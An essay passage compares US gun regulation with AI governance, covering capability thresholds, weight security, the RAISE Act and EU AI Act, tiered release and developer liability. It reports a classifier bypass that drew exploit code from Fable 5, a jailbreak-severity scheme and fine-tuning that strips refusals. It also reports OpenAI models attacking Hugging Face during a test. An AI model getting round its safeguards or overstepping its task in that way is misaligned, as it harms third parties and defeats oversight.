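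Companies also set their own thresholds, and these differ. Özcan and colleagues report that Anthropic warned in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. This is good evidence that standards are uneven, but weaker evidence that R1 was as dangerous, because those benchmarks did not measure the ability to help make such weapons.

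A threshold can also fail if people can cheaply modify a product that falls below it. Small illegal parts turn ordinary pistols into machine guns, and federal agents recovered 5,454 of these parts from 2017 to 2021, more than six times as many as in the previous five years. Fine-tuning can modify a model in a similar way, so a threshold for open-weight models needs to take into account what users can readily turn a model into, just as the ghost-gun rule takes into account what a buyer can readily make from a kit.

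### Locked guns and unreleased weights

Safe-storage laws, which require gun owners to keep guns away from children, have the best evidence of any law in the table. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* found that, of six kinds of gun law, these were the most likely to reduce gun deaths, although the estimated effects of individual laws were generally small and quite uncertain. According to Napoletano, storage laws work best when they cover negligent storage itself, instead of only punishing owners after something goes wrong.

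RAND noted in 2023 that the laws with the clearest effects, good or bad, govern how people store, carry or use guns they already own. Background checks and waiting periods mostly affect new purchases, which add little each year to the hundreds of millions of guns Americans already own. That may be why these laws' effects are harder to detect. AI models, by contrast, are soon surpassed by much more capable ones, so a control on new releases could affect the most dangerous models within a year or two if it covered all the leading developers.

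The AI counterpart of a gun safe is the security around weights that a developer has not published. The developer can encrypt the weights, limit which employees may use them and watch for large outgoing transfers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways someone might steal weights and described five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states.

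The evidence on gun storage doesn't show that a similar duty would protect AI models, because a cabinet that keeps out a fourteen-year-old would not stop a foreign intelligence service. The reason for the duty still applies, though, because whoever holds something dangerous can secure it far more easily than strangers can protect themselves from its misuse. For an open-weight model, the duty ends at publication, but it matters until then, since a thief could take the model before the developer has tested it or decided whether to release it.

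### The legal duties in New York and Europe

Many of these measures are voluntary, but two laws require some of them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. It will require large developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller company could publish a powerful open-weight model without these duties.

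The EU's AI Act requires more. All providers of general-purpose models must have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act excuses providers of free and open-source models from some of the paperwork, unless the models pose systemic risk.

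An open-weight developer can publish a plan, test a model and guard the weights before release as well as any other developer, but it can report only the incidents it hears about. Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release, so it encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model.

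### Twenty days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen the conversation and stop Fable from answering requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous.

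Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the government learned of this, it issued the order that led Anthropic to switch off both models on 12 June. The order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

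Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero, and the order took a tool away from everyone while an equivalent one remained free to download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, just under three weeks after the order.

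Officials could not have known on the first afternoon how serious the bypass was, and a brief suspension of a closed model can be reversed. But they had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic now proposes to score each jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easy it is for others to discover. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure, which is essentially marginal risk.

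### Who decides, and who gets left out

The June order shows why people worry about discretionary power, and so does the history of American gun permits. Martin Luther King applied for a permit to carry a gun after his house was bombed in 1956, and the Alabama authorities refused him. Written criteria and a right of appeal make such power harder to abuse, and AI access needs both, whether a company or an official chooses the users.

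Open Source Defense goes further and denies that AI regulation is inevitable. It concedes that Anthropic and OpenAI might not survive if they defied the government, but says that companies that give in won't be worth defending. That is unfair to the customers who needed the models back. But if a company's survival depends on staying on good terms with officials, its cooperation isn't really voluntary, even if the executive order calls it that.

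Verified access can also exclude the people it is meant to serve. The June order applied to all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, and some American organisations regained Mythos 5 while partners abroad were still waiting. Nationality is easy to write into a rule, but it is a poor guide to whether someone intends to attack or defend. A volunteer in Brazil, for example, may maintain a program that American banks depend on.

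Identity checks threaten privacy more for AI than for guns. A gun dealer learns who bought a pistol but not what the buyer does with it, whereas an AI company can connect a verified name with everything that person asks. Federal law requires the FBI to destroy its identifying records of approved gun buyers within 24 hours. An AI company could likewise delete identity documents after checking them, or have another firm confirm that a user qualifies without passing on the name. It would still need some record of use to detect attacks, so some of the threat to privacy would remain.

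Regulation can also protect established companies. The Gun Control Act of 1968 kept many cheap foreign handguns out of the United States but let American manufacturers keep making similar ones. Anthropic is drafting its jailbreak standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and it doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before Fable's launch, an expense few small companies could afford. The revenue threshold in the RAISE Act spares smaller developers this kind of burden but leaves a gap in coverage. Rules based on a model's tested abilities would close the gap, and public testing laboratories could keep the cost down.

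### Release by degrees

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose a middle position, in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that this is safe. Most models could remain free to download, including many that are already public. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but was valuable to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download it. Others might use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they could run experiments without getting the weights. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biology.

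This would answer several of the objections better than a ban or a completely closed system. Ordinary users would keep their independence, and a qualified researcher would not need to be a large company's customer. The proposal's model for restricted downloads is medical research, where scientists have to apply and meet security standards to get genetic or health data from dbGaP, an American archive, or from the UK Biobank.

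The comparison with medical data is imperfect because a leaked model could harm anyone, not just the people in a database. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked even though researchers were approved individually. Restricted downloads therefore make sense for a model whose leak would be tolerable. For more dangerous models, a sandbox is safer because researchers can use the model without downloading it, although they then depend on whoever runs the sandbox.

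Özcan and colleagues admit that the system would cost money to run, and that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. They also say there is no common standard yet for deciding a model's tier. Until there is, a developer that wants to publish a model can choose its own test and declare that the model has passed.

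## Who is responsible when the tool is misused?

Permits, tests and locks sometimes fail, and someone then has to bear the loss. People who use the National Rifle Association (NRA) slogan "Guns don't kill people; people kill people" think it should be the shooter. An AI developer whose model is used in a fraud can make much the same argument about the swindler.

### Are tools neutral?

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the slogan by arguing that tools contain no values. Miller sets out and disputes this argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*. Pitt holds that values motivate people to act, and that if designers could put values into objects, we should be able to find those values there. He discusses the low bridges over the Long Island parkways, which the planner Robert Moses allegedly built to keep buses, and therefore many Black New Yorkers, away from the beaches. Historians dispute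 the story, but Pitt says that even if it is true, someone inspecting the bridges will find only bricks and measurements.

Miller replies that an object embodies a particular value if it does something that serves that value, it needs certain physical features to do so, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. A public bench with high bars between the seats meets these conditions if the bars are there only to stop homeless people from lying down. A hunting rifle is harder to classify, because the features that make it deadly to people also make it useful for hunting deer.

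In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999), the French sociologist Bruno Latour argues that a person and a gun together may pursue an aim that neither had before. Someone who meant only to injure an enemy may, once armed, want to kill. Latour concludes that neither guns nor people kill by themselves, and that responsibility must be shared among everything that took part.

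People differ in how much a gun changes them. Miller carried an M-16 during about three years of military service, and to him it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that he would eventually fire it. Cook and Ludwig found that guns make crime deadlier but not clearly more common. This supports only part of Latour's view, because it suggests that guns change how fights end but doesn't show that they change what people want.

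Nobody can sue a gun, so responsibility can only be shared among people, including those who made and sold the gun. Pitt's argument doesn't excuse them. Petrol is neutral, but a shopkeeper who sells it to a man shouting that he will burn down his neighbour's house is still partly to blame for the fire.

### When the tool makes the plan

A gun gives its owner more force to carry out a plan they already have, but a chatbot can supply the plan or encourage someone who is still undecided. An AI agent can also carry out a task by taking steps its user never considered. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to do well on a test, though nobody had asked them to break into another company.

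"People kill people" doesn't help much when nobody is malicious. Pitt could still say that the models had no values and only OpenAI's employees did. That would be consistent with the claim that tools are neutral, but it would direct attention to the developer, whereas the NRA uses its slogan to direct attention away from the manufacturer.

Miller's test works better for AI safeguards than for rifles. Trained refusals exist mainly to prevent harm, so a model that has them embodies some concern for safety. If someone removes them and advertises the result to swindlers, the altered model embodies a very different purpose. But removing refusals alone does not prove a bad purpose, since security researchers also need models that will discuss attacks. The person's other changes, and how they promote the model, are better evidence.

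### The gun makers' immunity

In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 shops and 4 distributors, arguing that the industry was a public nuisance that imposed costs on the city's police, fire department and public hospital. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), plaintiffs representing 30 states brought suits of this kind. Congress ended most of them with the 2005 act of that name, which bars civil suits against gun manufacturers and sellers over harm from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun.

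The U.S. Code's *Sec. 7903* (2009) lists six exceptions. A victim may sue a seller for negligent entrustment if the seller supplied a gun to someone the seller knew, or should have known, was likely to use it dangerously. The same exception covers some sellers who break safety laws. Victims may sue a person convicted of knowingly supplying a gun for a crime. Buyers may sue for breach of contract or warranty. People may sue over injuries caused by a defective gun, unless somebody fired it in a deliberate crime. The US attorney general may enforce federal gun laws.

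The remaining exception, known as the predicate exception, has caused the most argument. It allows a suit if a manufacturer or seller knowingly broke a law that applies to the sale or marketing of guns, and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. Families of victims of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting used it to sue over the killer's rifle and its marketing, which they said promoted illegal attacks in breach of Connecticut's unfair trade law. Connecticut's Supreme Court let the case proceed, and the families settled with Remington for $73 million in 2022. But a federal appeals court refused to let New York City use the exception for a claim under a general nuisance law.

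### Mexico's case against Smith & Wesson

Mexico tried to use the predicate exception in 2021, when it sued seven American gun makers and a distributor for allegedly aiding and abetting dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. The Congressional Research Service reports that about two-thirds of the guns recovered in Mexico and traced by the ATF from 2019 to 2024 came from the United States.

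The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, in June 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025). Kagan explained that a company aids and abets a crime only if it takes part in the crime and wants it to succeed. Knowing that some customers will break the law is not enough, and failing to stop them is rarely enough.

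Kagan illustrated the standard with two earlier cases. In the 1940s a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average physician needed. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, although officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. The Court held that the pharmacy had joined in his crimes. In 2023, by contrast, the Court rejected a suit against Twitter and other social media companies whose platforms the terrorist group ISIS had used. The companies knew ISIS was using their platforms, but their relationship with it was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", as it was with their other users.

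The gun makers were more like Twitter. They sold to independent distributors, not directly to dealers, and Mexico identified no crooked dealer they had knowingly helped. Mexico also complained that some guns had Spanish names and designs that cartels liked, but Kagan noted that these might also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. Mexico's objection that criminals could remove the serial numbers failed partly because federal law did not require tamper-proof ones.

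Under this standard, a developer that releases a model to everyone would almost never be an accomplice to a user's crime, even if it knew that some users would be criminals. But the Court was deciding only whether the gun makers were accomplices. The 2005 act rules out most negligence claims against gun makers. AI developers have no such immunity, so a victim can still argue that a developer was negligent in releasing a model.

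Some senators want to protect gun makers further. In June, Senator Cornyn announced a bill with 16 Republican sponsors (*Cornyn, Senate GOP Colleagues Introduce Bill to Increase Protections for Firearms Industry*, 2026). A draft, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would extend the immunity to harm from a criminal's "alteration, or modification" of a gun. This matters because Chicago sued Glock in 2024 for selling pistols that criminals can easily convert into machine guns. The draft would also limit the predicate exception to laws written specifically for the gun trade, which would probably rule out the legal argument that the Sandy Hook families used.

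### Should makers pay for strangers' crimes?

The economic case for liability is that a company takes more care when it has to pay for the harm its product does. Otherwise that harm is an externality, which the company has little financial reason to prevent. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who opposed the 2005 act, pointed out that the law generally holds people responsible for their own negligence even when someone else is also to blame. She said no other American industry had the immunity the act gave gun companies.

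Senator Larry Craig, the act's sponsor, replied that the suits offended common sense and fairness and did nothing to reduce gun crime. It seems unfair to make a company pay for a murder it did not want and could not have prevented. In a separate opinion in the Mexico case, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also stressed that Congress wanted legislatures rather than courts to decide what the gun industry must do.

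Both sides exaggerated. Opponents of the act noted that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the gun industry, but a single suit for the cost of a city's gun violence could bankrupt a company. Craig's claim that liability does nothing is also doubtful. According to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service, the act increased the supply of handguns but had little effect on long guns. That suggests the threat of suits had affected manufacturers' behavior, but it doesn't show how many crimes the suits would have prevented.

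The kind of liability matters a great deal for something given away free. Suppose an open-weight model is worth $20 million to the world, but its developer collects only $2 million of that, and swindlers will use the model to steal $5 million. Spending $1 million to filter the training data would cut the thefts to $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which here means filtering.

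| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's profit | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Releases the model unfiltered | $2 million | $15 million |
| Negligence | Filters, then releases | $1 million | $17 million |
| Strict liability | Doesn't release | $0 | $0 |

Strict liability gives the worst result in this example because the developer would pay for all of the harm but collect only a tenth of the benefit. If the developer sold access and collected $10 million, it would filter, release the model and pay the victims. Negligence gives the best result here, as it did in Varian's account of computer security, but victims would still bear the remaining $2 million. It also depends on judges knowing which precautions are worth taking, and Moonshot's filtering achieved rather little for hacking skills.

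### What AI developers can be sued for

Jeremy Howard has argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm. In a 2024 statement quoted by Willison (2024), he applied this point to liability, warning that if the law made the creators of such tools liable for misuse, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to build them. He again preferred to regulate uses, particularly in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

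The lack of a guarantee is a good argument against strict liability but a weak one against a negligence rule, which requires only reasonable care. His worry about big companies is more serious, since even a developer that wins in court has to pay its lawyers. Regulating uses would work for a hospital, which could lose its licence, but would do little about a swindler, whose use of the model is already illegal.

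The best-known suits concern closed chatbots and people who harmed themselves or others. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbot. The company settled in January 2026, before any higher court ruled. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI, which denied responsibility and blamed his death partly on misuse of ChatGPT. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. Adams was not the user, so her position was like that of a bystander who is shot.

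In all three cases a company ran the chatbot on its own service and could have monitored the conversations. An open-weight developer can't do this, which may make it harder to sue. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) explains that such a developer can argue it wasn't careless, because nobody can build safeguards that users can't remove. If judges accept this, a company could reduce its liability by giving up control of its model, which is a bad incentive. The paper suggests that judges could instead ask whether releasing the model was reasonable, given that the developer knew it could neither control misuse nor undo the release.

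Lawmakers have moved both to expand and to limit AI developers' liability. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. A federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would let victims sue over defective AI products, and would treat a business that substantially modifies a system as its developer. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 would instead protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish enough information about them. It would do little to protect an open-weight developer if a criminal used its model.

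The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and don't require the victim to prove negligence. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Nobel and colleagues find this approach promising because it protects volunteers, whose projects mostly lack insurance and could not survive a lawsuit. It is less clear how the exemption would apply to a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its other products.

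### One fraud under two sets of rules

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model. A programmer removes its safeguards, fine-tunes it to impersonate bank employees and posts the new version online. A swindler then uses it to cheat a retired teacher out of $40,000. The swindler has committed a crime and owes the teacher the money under any set of rules. But he is abroad and has spent it, so the teacher looks for somebody else to sue.

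If the rules for guns applied to AI, the teacher's claim against the company would almost certainly fail, because a stranger's criminal misuse caused the loss. The teacher might argue that the immunity doesn't cover a model that somebody has altered, but the wording in the June 2026 draft would defeat that argument. The exceptions wouldn't help either, because the company broke no law on selling models, and the exceptions for negligent entrustment and defective products cover physical injury or property damage, not stolen savings.

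The programmer would be less protected. The 2005 act protects gun manufacturers only if they have a federal licence, so someone who alters guns in a garage without one gets no immunity. If the same condition applied to AI, the teacher could sue the programmer under ordinary law. The claim would be strong if the programmer had advertised the model to swindlers, much as the pharmacy served the doctor, and much weaker if the programmer had posted it for security researchers and knew nothing of the fraud.

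Under the ordinary law that now applies to AI, the teacher can sue the company for negligence but would probably still lose. American courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, which they leave to contract law, and the teacher has no contract with the company. The teacher would also have to prove which model the swindler used and that the company's carelessness was a proximate cause of the theft. The company could reply that many other models can imitate a bank employee, so its release added very little danger. The site that hosted the altered model might claim protection under Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post, although Nobel and colleagues consider that defence untested.

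The two sets of rules would differ more if the harm were physical. Suppose another criminal uses an altered version of the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The rule about financial losses would no longer protect the company, and under ordinary law the patient's family could win by proving that the company released the model carelessly and that this led to the death. Under the gun rules, the company would probably be immune even if it had been careless.
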